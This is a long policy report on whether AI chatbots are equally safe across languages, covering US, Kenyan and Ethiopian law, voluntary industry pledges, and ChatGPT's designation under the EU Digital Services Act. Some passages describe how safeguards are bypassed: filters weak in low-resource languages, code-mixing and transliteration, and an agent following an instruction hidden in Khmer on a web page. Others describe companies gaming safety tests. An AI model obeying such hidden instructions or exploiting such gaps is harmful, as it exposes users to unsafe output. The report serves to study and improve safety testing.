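US federal policy has become less supportive of language access since 2025. On 1 March 2025, President Donald Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order. The order revoked a 2000 order that had required federal agencies to plan how people with limited English could use their services and to issue guidance to the organisations they fund. The new order did not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages. In July 2025, the Justice Department told agencies to reduce non-essential multilingual services and encouraged them to consider AI and machine translation for the rest.

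An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress or, by itself, a regulation. The rule requiring human review was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. But in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules against unintentional discrimination. The health department's rules still prohibit intentional and unintentional discrimination against people with limited English, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group.

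That protection depends heavily on the government's willingness to enforce it. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) concerned Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI rules against unintentional discrimination, which is the kind a poor machine translation would usually cause.

### US state laws on frontier models and companion chatbots

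California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most capable models must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and must report serious incidents to the state. The Act does not mention which languages they should test in. Because it mostly requires disclosure, a developer could comply while testing only in English, provided it described its methods truthfully.

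SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is more useful to people who speak other languages, although it doesn't mention them either. Since January 2026, a company may not let a chatbot that simulates relationships talk to users without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

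The law protects users in California whatever language they speak. If a chatbot converses fluently in Spanish but recognises suicidal thoughts only in English, its company would struggle to argue that it has the required protocol for Spanish-speaking users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court may have to decide this. The company could reply that the law requires a protocol but does not require it to work every time. That defence would be stronger if the protocol failed occasionally than if it never worked in Spanish.

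The law also does not specify what makes a referral useful. An English-speaking crisis line may be little help to someone who has just described their distress in Vietnamese.

New York's law on AI companions has required a similar protocol since November 2025, and it also does not mention language. The state's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, does not mention it either. American states have written rules for particular languages in other areas. Section 1632 of California's Civil Code, for example, requires a business that negotiates certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to give the customer a translation before they sign. The duty depends on the language the business used with the customer, so the business cannot avoid it by advertising only in English. Lawmakers could apply the same test to chatbots, because the companies that run them can see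 which language each conversation is in.

### Kenya and Ethiopia: leverage over a foreign provider

Kenya's constitution gives courts more grounds for addressing unequal safety across languages than most AI laws do. Article 27, which the petitioners in the Nairobi case against Meta rely on, prohibits discrimination on grounds including language. Article 46 gives consumers the right to goods and services of reasonable quality, to the information they need to benefit from them, and to the protection of their health and safety. Article 46 applies to private companies as well as public bodies. A Swahili speaker who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could rely on Article 46 for a minimum standard of safety, and on Article 27 if English speakers received better advice.

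No Kenyan court has yet applied either article in this way to a chatbot. Swahili is an official language alongside English, so a company would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect people to use its chatbot in Swahili. Speakers of Dholuo or Kikuyu could still claim discrimination, but they might find it harder to show that a company had offered them a service in their language.

The winner of such a case would still have to enforce the ruling against a company whose staff, money and models are usually abroad. Kenya has had some success when a foreign company needed to operate in the country. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans. The government suspended its work in 2023, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the data. But Worldcoin had to scan people in person, while a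 chatbot company can serve Kenyans without employing anybody in the country.

A government can also threaten to block a product, but this is difficult for a democratic government to do. In July 2022, after Global Witness published its test of Facebook advertisements in English and Swahili, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission gave Facebook seven days to comply with the law or face suspension. Ministers quickly said the government would not shut it down. An election was days away, and a ban would have silenced ordinary users along with the people spreading hatred.

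Ethiopia has been more willing to block platforms. In February 2023 it restricted Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and YouTube for about five months during a dispute within the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. A block can put pressure on a company, but it also cuts users off from any warnings and reporting tools the product offers. Ethiopia's 2020 law against hate speech doesn't require platforms to have moderators for each language.

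Article 5 of Ethiopia's constitution gives all the country's languages equal state recognition. Tigrinya and Oromo speakers therefore have more equal status in law than speakers of Romanian in Wales or Russian in Latvia. But the article does not bind Meta, and it did not ensure that anyone could moderate posts in Tigrinya or Oromo when the war began.

### How the national rules compare

| Country | Rule | What it says on language | Kind of duty | In force? |
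|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act codes, ICU C6 | Consider UK users' languages when resourcing moderation | Process | Yes, since March 2025 |
| Canada | Official Languages Act | Equal quality in English and French from federal bodies and Air Canada | Outcome, mainly for public bodies | Yes |
| Canada (Quebec) | Charter of the French Language, section 52.1 | French software at least technically equivalent | Outcome, but untested for safeguards | Yes |
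| India | Information Technology Rules | Terms in English or 22 Indian languages | Disclosure | Yes |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Local languages as a benefit of AI | None; voluntary | Published November 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Language comprehension in the definition of AI | Process, with no language requirement | Yes, with fines suspended at first |
| United States | Section 1557 health regulation | Human review of important machine translations | Process, with a minimum standard of accuracy | Yes, as of July 2026 |
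| United States (California) | SB 53, frontier models | Nothing | Mostly disclosure | Yes, since January 2026 |
| United States (California) | SB 243, companion chatbots | Nothing, but protects all users in the state | Process and disclosure | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Kenya | Constitution, Articles 27 and 46 | No discrimination by language; safe services for consumers | Possible outcome duty, untested for chatbots | Yes |
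| Ethiopia | Constitution, Article 5 | Equal state recognition of all Ethiopian languages | Status only; binds the state | Yes |

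## Voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026: the pledge to test in more languages

AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. In February 2026 at least eleven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages. Bhatia and colleagues call this the first pledge of its kind. It concerns testing, so a company could keep it and still offer a chatbot that is much less safe in Hausa than in English. The pledge may not even require the tests to cover safety.

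### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have employees and outsiders try to make new models misbehave before release, and that they would publish reports on the models' limitations. They agreed to look for risks including help with weapons and hacking, as well as bias and discrimination. The promises did not mention which languages to test in, so a company could keep them while testing only in English.

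That October, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. The code asks developers to find and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to publish its capabilities and limitations. A chatbot that is much less safe in Burmese than in English has a serious limitation, so an honest report under the code should include it. But the code does not ask developers to test in Burmese, and a company that hasn't done so may not know there is a weakness to report.

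At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concern severe risks from the most capable models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model when they assess its risks. Language is arguably part of that context, and of the "contextual" setting in the EU AI Act. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether a company had met that deadline, which they cannot do for the later pledge on languages.

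### What the companies promised in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in this series. On 19 February 2026 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, companies will publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI. The second is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Evaluations are tests of how a system performs.

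The fullest account of the second commitment is a news agency report, IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The stated aim is the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". Companies will work with governments and local organisations on data sets, standard tests and expertise for "underrepresented languages and cultural contexts". The companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes similar wording from the Indian ministry.

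The companies therefore agreed to help build better tests. They did not agree that their products would pass them.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists seven global signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket). There may be one or two more, because the minister called twelve leaders to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Mistral AI, xAI and Zhipu signed in Seoul but are not on the list. Neither is Alibaba, whose Qwen2.5 refused less than a third of harmful requests in low-resource languages in tests by Aziz, Hanif and Koto. Anyone can download Qwen models and build a product on them, so many users would remain unprotected even if Google and OpenAI tested better.

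None of these accounts mentions a list of languages, a pass mark, a duty to fix the problems that tests find, or a body to check compliance. Suppose a signatory builds a good test in Hindi and finds that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice four times as often in Hindi as in English. Even if it changed nothing in response, it would still have strengthened its multilingual evaluations.

The lack of a language list probably matters most for people whose languages have little commercial value. "Underrepresented" could include Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but much less text online than English. Companies competing for Indian customers have good reason to start with it. A company that tested in Hindi and Tamil but not Oromo would have kept the pledge as reported.

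According to The Asia Group, the pledge calls for companies to publish the usage statistics by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. The Asia Group gives no date for the language tests. Companies should report progress on both commitments through existing channels, such as the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run that framework since February 2025 and publishes the reports companies submit, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. These reports are the companies' own descriptions of their practices, so a company could describe its Tamil testing at length without giving any failure rates.

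There are reasonable arguments for a loose pledge. The signatories range from Google to Soket, a small Indian start-up that could not afford to test in 50 languages. The tests are also immature. In the joint test by AI safety institutes, the automated judge missed about half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese, and a fixed pass mark based on a judge like that would have given products credit for harmful answers it missed. Politics was another obstacle to a stricter pledge. The United States endorsed the summit's separate declaration, but Brookings, an American think tank, notes that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether in a speech in New Delhi.

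These arguments explain the lack of pass marks better than the lack of published results. A small company can publish the results of a small test, and a company unsure of its judge can disclose that uncertainty alongside its results.

### Effective or safe?

Published accounts leave it unclear whether the pledge was about safety. Fortune (2026) reported it under a heading about safety commitments, but described the aim as making models "more reliable and accessible beyond English‑speaking markets". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists linguistic diversity among the subjects that took the summit's discussions "beyond safety". Vaishnaw told the audience the tests would ensure that AI "works effectively across languages and across countries".

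Taken at face value, effectiveness is closest to equal quality, but it also covers some matters of safety. It would cover over-blocking, because a chatbot that refuses harmless questions in Punjabi is not working effectively for Punjabi speakers. It would also cover the list of herbal remedies that chatbots gave in Pashto to a person with chest pain, because a chatbot that misses serious symptoms gives bad health advice.

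A model can work effectively in a language, in a narrow sense, and still comply with harmful requests, such as by explaining in fluent Igbo how to build a bomb. A company that honoured the pledge by improving a weak model's Igbo without changing its safeguards could even make the model more dangerous, because it would no longer garble its harmful answers.

The pledge does not seem to cover equal access to complaints or crisis services, though a company could decide to test its crisis referrals as a "real-world use case".

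The summit's other documents give some further reason to read the pledge narrowly. The Indian government's list of outcomes, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, has separate entries for child safety and for a "Trusted AI Commons", which The Asia Group describes as a shared collection of tools and tests for secure and reliable AI. The hosts could therefore address safety outside the pledge. But the pledge is flexible enough that signatories can count safety tests towards it, even though they can also ignore safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, evidently sees a connection between the pledge and safety, because it cites the pledge in its July 2026 brief on weapons and hacking risks.

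### How the Frontier Model Forum would test

The brief describes what a good test involves much more specifically than the pledge does. But it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and members of the group that issued it don't have to follow the emerging practices it describes.

The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. To see why, suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests in each of three languages, first to the model alone and then to the product with its filters.

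| Language | Harmful answers from the model alone | Harmful answers from the product |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 1 |
| Korean | 30 | 2 |
| Khmer | 30 | 28 |

In this invented example, the model is equally weak in Korean and Khmer, but the filters catch 28 of the 30 harmful answers in Korean and only 2 in Khmer. The quickest fix for Khmer is a better filter. The model's weakness in Korean is less urgent, but it would still worry a business that builds its own product on the model without the filters. Testers would need to test the model without its filters to find the weakness in Korean, and the finished product to find the difference between Korean and Khmer users.

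The Forum also recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where that matters, instead of as one overall score. Testers should break the figures down by type of harm and by how they tried to get around the safeguards, and should report how often graders disagreed. The disagreement rate would help readers tell a real gap between languages from disagreement between graders.

For weapons and hacking, testers most need to know how much the model adds to what a person could have found without it, which can vary by language. A chatbot that repeats a laboratory method adds little if a web search in English already turns up most of it, but a great deal if a search in the user's language turns up nothing, at least when the user cannot read English. The Forum therefore wants a separate baseline for each language. It also points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly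 in languages other than English, so a test in English can underestimate what a model can reveal. This weakens the argument that an English test is enough to judge a model's most dangerous abilities.

Such tests are hard to staff because they require knowledge of both the language and the subject. The Forum wants native speakers to write and attempt the attacks, but a fluent Amharic speaker who knows no virology cannot tell whether an answer about a virus would work. Prompts about weapons can also leak through any translator or translation service that handles them, and export control laws may restrict who can see them in which country. The Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes do some of this work, since they can recruit local experts and keep the material secure.

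### Three tiers and a floor

The Forum's three tiers would be full testing, basic testing and, for low-resource languages, a safety floor and some investment in research. A company would choose top-tier languages based on their number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but choosing languages partly by available resources tends to put those with the weakest safeguards at the bottom, as Facebook's tiers did in Ethiopia. The floor would have to be high enough to prevent that, and even a high floor would still allow some languages to be safer than others. The Forum gives no figure for the floor, which could mean refusing 95% of dangerous requests in Khmer or running fifty prompts through a translator once a year.

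The Forum wants tests for deliberate attacks to cover more languages, because an attacker can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards. If a product had a 5% chance of a serious gap in each language, and the gaps were independent, the chance of at least one across 50 languages would be about 92%. The actual figure would be lower because languages with little text tend to fail together. Even so, a developer that has tested only its ten biggest languages cannot know which others are weak.

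The Forum describes attacks in which a request mixes two languages in one sentence, or spells words in another alphabet so that a filter no longer recognises them. It also warns about AI agents, which read web pages and documents on a user's behalf. An agent whose filters look mainly for suspicious English may follow an instruction hidden in Khmer on a web page, so weak safeguards in Khmer can also harm people who don't speak it.

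That gives companies a self-interested reason to make their products safe in small languages, and a strong one when the risk is weapons or hacking. It does little to protect a Khmer speaker who is suicidal or has been given the wrong dose of a medicine, because nobody gains an advantage over the company by exploiting those failures. The Forum notes that tests for harms such as hate speech and child safety already exist in more languages than tests for weapons and hacking, which partly explains the brief's narrow focus.

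### "An essential first step"

Bhatia, Wisniak and their co-authors work for civil society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India, and held a meeting on multilingual testing at the New Delhi summit. In April 2026 they welcomed the pledge as "an essential first step" that resulted from years of advocacy, but warned that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They describe it as a clear requirement to conduct multilingual tests, which seems generous given how much the companies may decide for themselves.

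Bhatia and colleagues mainly want tests that the companies do not control. They say that company policies neither encourage outside testing nor make it easy, and that researchers who probe a product without permission may face legal threats. They want good-faith research to have the kind of protection that many software companies already offer people who look for security flaws. Some AI companies give researchers special access, but the company chooses who gets it, so one worried about its record in Tigrinya could exclude everyone who speaks the language.

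They accept that companies will keep running their own tests, but want the detailed results published regularly. A company could still decide which problems to fix first, but the communities that helped with the tests could see whether anything had improved. They also want tests to match how people will use a product. For example, a chatbot that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog needs a test that reflects the obstacles women face in the Philippines as well as the language.

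The Forum is more cautious about publication, since a list of languages in which a model will help with nerve agents would be useful to people who want to make them. It favours publishing methods and summary results while keeping the sensitive prompts private. The two positions can be reconciled. A table of how often a chatbot misses suicidal thoughts in each language would not help an attacker, and most of the harms that worry civil society groups are like this. For weapons, a company could give the details to a safety institute and publish only whether each language met the floor.

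Neither proposal would make the pledge enforceable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about the risks of AI, told Fortune that it was a good sign there were any commitments at all, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

### What the signatories have done

Two signatories announced relevant plans in the days before the pledge, so those plans are not evidence that the pledge changed what the companies intended to do.

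Microsoft published *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) on 17 February. It said the company was helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, to Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. The partners were developing the pilot's 7,000 prompts, which combined text and images, around local risks instead of translating them from English. This is a safety test, and it goes further than the pledge requires. But it was unfinished in July, when the Frontier Model Forum reported that AILuminate covered twelve kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese and listed the five new languages as planned.

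Microsoft is also working on Samiksha, a set of tests built with Indian communities. According to Bhatia and colleagues, community health workers told the developers which words people use about their health and how long they like answers to be. By April, Microsoft's researchers had surveyed existing multilingual tests and found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one of them. The survey helps show where new tests are needed, but it does not measure how safe Microsoft's own products are in those languages.

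Anthropic (2026) announced on 16 February that it was building tests in Indian languages with the Indian company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, both of them Microsoft's partners on Samiksha. It planned to make the tests public. They measure how well its Claude models perform local tasks in fields such as farming and law, so they closely fit the pledge's wording about effectiveness. They could catch some harmful mistakes, such as bad advice about a pesticide, but they are not designed to check whether Claude refuses dangerous requests in Marathi. Anthropic had also spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages, and acknowledged that AI models still worked better in English.

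Other signatories launched models at the summit. Sarvam released two for 22 Indian languages, and Cohere's research arm released models for more than 70 languages, according to The Asia Group. Each launch adds to the number of languages in which somebody ought to test the safeguards.

The Forum's brief is the most substantial document on multilingual safety testing from the signatories' side since February, but it describes how companies could test and contains no results for any product. Companies' reports to the OECD may contain more. The OECD's next review will use the reports submitted by 1 September 2026 and could compare what each signatory has disclosed about the languages it tests.

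## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act from August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT could harm people in the EU, taking linguistic aspects into account, and reduce the risks it finds. This duty is binding, whereas OpenAI can largely decide what the New Delhi pledge requires. OpenAI won't have to publish, for example, how many of its moderators read Estonian or how accurate its filters are in that language, because the Act requires those figures from platforms but not from search engines.

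### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2026. The threshold is 45 million. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods, but the true figure would be below the threshold only if OpenAI had overcounted more than threefold. According to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the average rose to 185.6 million in the six months to September.

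It was less obvious that ChatGPT was a search engine. The Act defines one as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns "results in any format". ChatGPT fits this fairly well when it looks up web pages and writes an answer with links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) also cites the preamble of the EU AI Act, which accepts that a chatbot can be a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

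The courts may still have to decide whether that is right. No court had applied the definition to generative AI by February 2026, when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for the designation. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU courts.

The new duties begin within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's official notice, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) instead gives the end of December.

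### Search or every conversation?

The designation names ChatGPT, but the user count it is based on covers only search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If the duties cover only those queries, more than half of what people ask ChatGPT is not covered.

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* interprets the designation narrowly, as covering the parts of the product that retrieve information but not the parts that converse. Earlier decisions give this reading some support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

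A designated company must assess risks from its service and its "related systems". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that this duty could extend to ordinary chat as a related system of ChatGPT search, but they consider the question open.

The wider reading seems better, because the comparison with Snapchat is weak. People on Snapchat know whether they are posting to the public or messaging a friend. ChatGPT can start a search automatically, depending on the question, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so one conversation can move in and out of search without the user choosing it. It would be odd to check how ChatGPT treats a Slovak speaker in danger only when it has just opened a web page. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even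 when it answers from its training alone. Their argument fits less well with a definition about searching websites.

Speakers of small languages may lose the most protection under the narrow reading. When Nguyen and colleagues asked ChatGPT about mental health, a third of its answers in Twi had no source, probably because it had not searched. If ChatGPT also searches less often in Maltese than in English, a rule limited to search would cover a smaller share of conversations in Maltese.

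### What OpenAI must publish about language

The duty to assess risks in Article 34 applies to both search engines and platforms. Article 42 treats them differently, and the Commission's reporting templates reflect this difference, with each row labelled by the kind of company that must fill it in.

| Figure in the templates | Very large platforms | Very large search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, overall | Yes | Yes |
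| The same three measures for each official EU language | Yes | No |
| Moderators who understand each official EU language | Yes | No |
| Monthly users in each member state | Yes | Yes |

Companies leave the language rows blank for search engines, because the European Commission tells them to do so wherever a requirement does not apply. The instructions encourage all companies to break their figures down further, so OpenAI could volunteer a table by language. Google's first report gives little reason to expect one, because DFRLab found staff figures in it for five Google products, including YouTube and Maps, but not for Search.

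Whether OpenAI must report the language figures therefore depends on which label the Commission chose. Lorente and Gardhouse would have treated ChatGPT as partly a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it, called GPTs, for others to use. If the Commission had designated it as a platform, OpenAI would have had to fill in the language rows. But The Next Web argues that that label could also have given OpenAI the legal protection that companies get when they host other people's content.

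OpenAI's reports so far do little to fill the gap. In its report for 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that an earlier version of its moderation model had "limited support for non-English languages". It said the replacement, released that September, scored 42% better on an internal test that combined missed harm with false alarms, and that it improved in 98% of the languages tested. OpenAI named ten languages in which the new model beat the old model's English score. Seven are official EU languages, all widely spoken, including English, German, Polish and Portuguese. OpenAI's announcement of the model mentions a test of 40 languages, but the report does not show how far the new model's scores in the other languages fell below its score in English.

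The cover letter for the 2025 report, which covers ordinary ChatGPT as well as search, gives no figures by language. The templates did not require them for that year.

Even a full table by language would miss much of what can go wrong with a chatbot, because the reports deal mainly with moderation, such as closing an account or blocking a shared conversation. If ChatGPT gives a Maltese speaker dangerous medical advice and nobody reports it, OpenAI has taken no action to count. Error rates for ChatGPT's own answers would help, but the templates don't require any company to report them.

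OpenAI's handling of complaints raises a separate problem, because its help page asks people to write in English and says that it will run messages in other languages through translation tools and reply in English. The notice appears between the contact details for authorities and those for users, so it is unclear whether it applies to both. The request is reasonable for a ministry, but an English reply to a complaint about a harmful answer may not help a Lithuanian user who cannot read English. English speakers may not be well served either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a campaign group's test of how the company handles reports of harmful content.

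### A risk assessment that takes language seriously

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that companies have little guidance on how to assess the risks of a chatbot, and that AI products change faster than traditional platforms. A test from January may be out of date by March if OpenAI replaces the model in between.

The Act does not specify what considering "linguistic aspects" involves. At a minimum, OpenAI would need to know how many people in the EU use ChatGPT in each language, including languages without official EU status, such as Russian and Turkish. It would then need separate test results for the languages and harms that matter most, and reasons for leaving the others out.

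The Commission lists elections as one of the risks. Estonia is due to elect its parliament in March 2027, about two months after OpenAI's duties begin. Estonians can vote online only until the evening before election day. If a chatbot tells someone on Saturday that they can still vote online on Sunday, they could wait and miss the chance to vote, unless they can get to a polling station.

A useful test would start with questions that Estonians actually ask, written in Estonian and in Russian, which many Estonian citizens speak at home. Testers would put each question to ChatGPT several times and have an expert in Estonian election law mark the answers. They would also record whether ChatGPT searched the web and what it cited, because an answer in perfect Estonian may rest on an English article about the previous election. If ChatGPT got 2% of answers wrong in English and 9% in Estonian, then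 among 50,000 people asking in Estonian, about 3,500 more would get a wrong answer than at the English error rate. OpenAI could respond by making ChatGPT consult the electoral authority's website before answering any question about voting.

The assessment should also cover deliberate misuse. Testers could ask ChatGPT in both Estonian and English to write a fake official notice that polling stations had closed early, then compare its refusals.

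A company that ranked languages only by their number of speakers would pay too little attention to self-harm conversations in Lithuanian. The language has fewer than three million speakers in the EU, but Lithuania has long had one of the EU's highest suicide rates. The tests would need whole conversations rather than single questions, because people may hint at their distress over many messages. Lithuanian speakers, preferably with clinical experience, would need to write these conversations, using the indirect expressions people use and typing them as they would be typed on a phone, where many people leave out the marks on letters such as š and ė.

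The testers would check whether ChatGPT noticed the danger, withheld information about methods, and offered a crisis line that exists and answers in Lithuanian. They would also include harmless conversations, such as one about a sad novel, to see whether it overreacted. The number of conversations matters too, because even if ChatGPT handled all of 50 well, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, which would be alarming in a product that so many people use.

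ChatGPT will probably search the web for most questions about an election date, so even the narrow reading of the scope covers them. But it may talk with a suicidal person for an hour without searching, and on the narrow reading the duty might begin only when it looked up a crisis line's number.

### What auditors and researchers could ask for

An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. The auditor could ask which languages OpenAI tested, who graded the answers, and what OpenAI did about the worst results. If OpenAI wrote in its assessment only that ChatGPT "supports" Lithuanian, the auditor could ask for evidence. But the auditor could not treat a safety gap between Lithuanian and English as a violation in itself.

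Vetted researchers, whose projects a national regulator has approved, can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks and how well the company has reduced them. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A researcher could ask OpenAI in how many of every 100,000 conversations in each official language its systems detect a risk of self-harm, and in how many of those ChatGPT then offers a crisis line.

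Such figures would describe real conversations, which outside tests cannot do. If the detection rate in Lithuanian were a tenth of the English rate, the system would most likely be missing people in danger, though differences in how people use ChatGPT could explain some of the gap.

Access may be slow. OpenAI can object on grounds of confidentiality and trade secrets, and conversations about suicide are very private, so researchers would probably get only totals. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight data requests that the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. A second right, open to researchers without this approval, covers data that is publicly accessible on a service. It is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because chatbot conversations are mostly private.

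The public may not see OpenAI's first assessment until 2028. The Commission designated the first large platforms in April 2023, and their assessments appeared in late 2024, about a year and a half later.

### Compliance and other chatbots by December 2026

The new duties had not yet begun in early December 2026, so there was no compliance to judge. On 17 November, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page listed only the Digital Services Act reports for 2024 and 2025. The next report is due by the end of February 2027.

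In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. A similar interval for ChatGPT would put any decision on its first risk assessment in the second half of 2028.

ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be designated in its own right, and it still appeared to be the only one. Smaller rivals are far below the threshold. For example, DuckDuckGo estimates on its *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page that its chatbot Duck.ai had about 0.6 million monthly users in the EU in mid-2026.

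A chatbot inside a larger service can also come under the Act through that service's designation. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission has been investigating Grok since January 2026 under X's designation as a platform. But the language figures that X must report describe how it moderates content on the network, so they would not show whether Grok gives safer answers in Polish than in English.

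## Could a parity rule be enforced?

A regulator could probably enforce a minimum level of safety in every language a large company serves, but strict equality would be harder to enforce. Detecting a gap between two languages takes more than twice as many test answers as checking one language against a fixed limit, and luck or a poor grader can make a gap appear where none exists. Either rule would depend heavily on tests that companies run themselves, so lawmakers would have to plan for cheating.

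### Five ways to write the rule

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in English and Latvian. Lawmakers could require equal error rates in the two languages, set a minimum standard for each, make the company publish its test results, ban it from offering an untested Latvian version, or let injured users sue.

Under an equality rule, the regulator would compare the share of unsafe answers in each language and check that the difference stayed within a set margin. The company could pass by making its English version less safe, or by choosing a test on which the two languages happened to get similar results. If the rule prohibited only a "statistically significant" gap, a small test would give the company the best chance of passing, because a test of 100 answers per language would usually fail to detect a doubling of the unsafe rate from 2% to 4%.

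The petitioners suing Meta in Nairobi come closest to asking a court for equality. Among researchers, Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to judge a service partly by how much worse it protects some language communities than others, but do not propose a legal limit on the difference.

A safety floor would instead cap the rate of unsafe answers in each language, at 4% for example. The company would gain nothing by making its English version worse, but it could leave English at 1% and Latvian at 3.9%. Lawmakers would also struggle to choose the cap, since one loose enough for the weakest language would be very easy to meet in English.

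The easiest way for a company to get around a floor is to use an easy test. It could also train its model on the test questions, deliberately or not. The Frontier Model Forum warns that most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones, so if the English version leaked into the training data, the model has in effect been trained on the translation too. A regulator would need to commission its own questions in Latvian, keep them secret and replace them regularly. The Forum supports a floor for low-resource languages, but as a voluntary practice and only for weapons and hacking.

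A publication rule would require the company to release its results for each language, including the bad ones. The regulator would check that the figures were complete and accurate, which has proved difficult under the Digital Services Act. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) points out that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the EU's public database. The paper proposes recalculating the figures in each report from the database, then comparing the database with the platform's internal records. The comparison with internal records matters more, because the company supplies both the report and the database, and recalculating would reveal only contradictions between them.

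The recalculation is currently impossible for language. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million entries in the database for *Trading nuance for scale?* and noted that platforms do not have to record the language of the content they moderate, so nobody outside a platform can work out how many posts it removed in Latvian, for example.

A company can also evade a publication rule through its choice of definitions. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. One such decision is whether an English refusal counts as a safe answer to a Latvian speaker in distress. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

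Bhatia and colleagues favour publication. So do Sabadin and colleagues, who want companies to report performance by language in their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Sabadin and colleagues are linked to Tuteliq, a company that might gain customers from such a rule.

A ban on untested languages would work somewhat like the approval of a medicine, since a company would have to show the regulator its tests in Latvian, for example, before launch. The regulator could easily check that a test exists, but would find it harder to judge whether the test was any good. A company could run twenty prompts through a translator and call that a test. It could also try to avoid the ban by removing Latvian from its menus while the model still answered in Latvian. EU lawmakers have accepted the principle for high-risk systems, which providers must test before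 sale. The Forum's coverage tiers, by contrast, are based on the assumption that companies will serve some languages after only basic testing.

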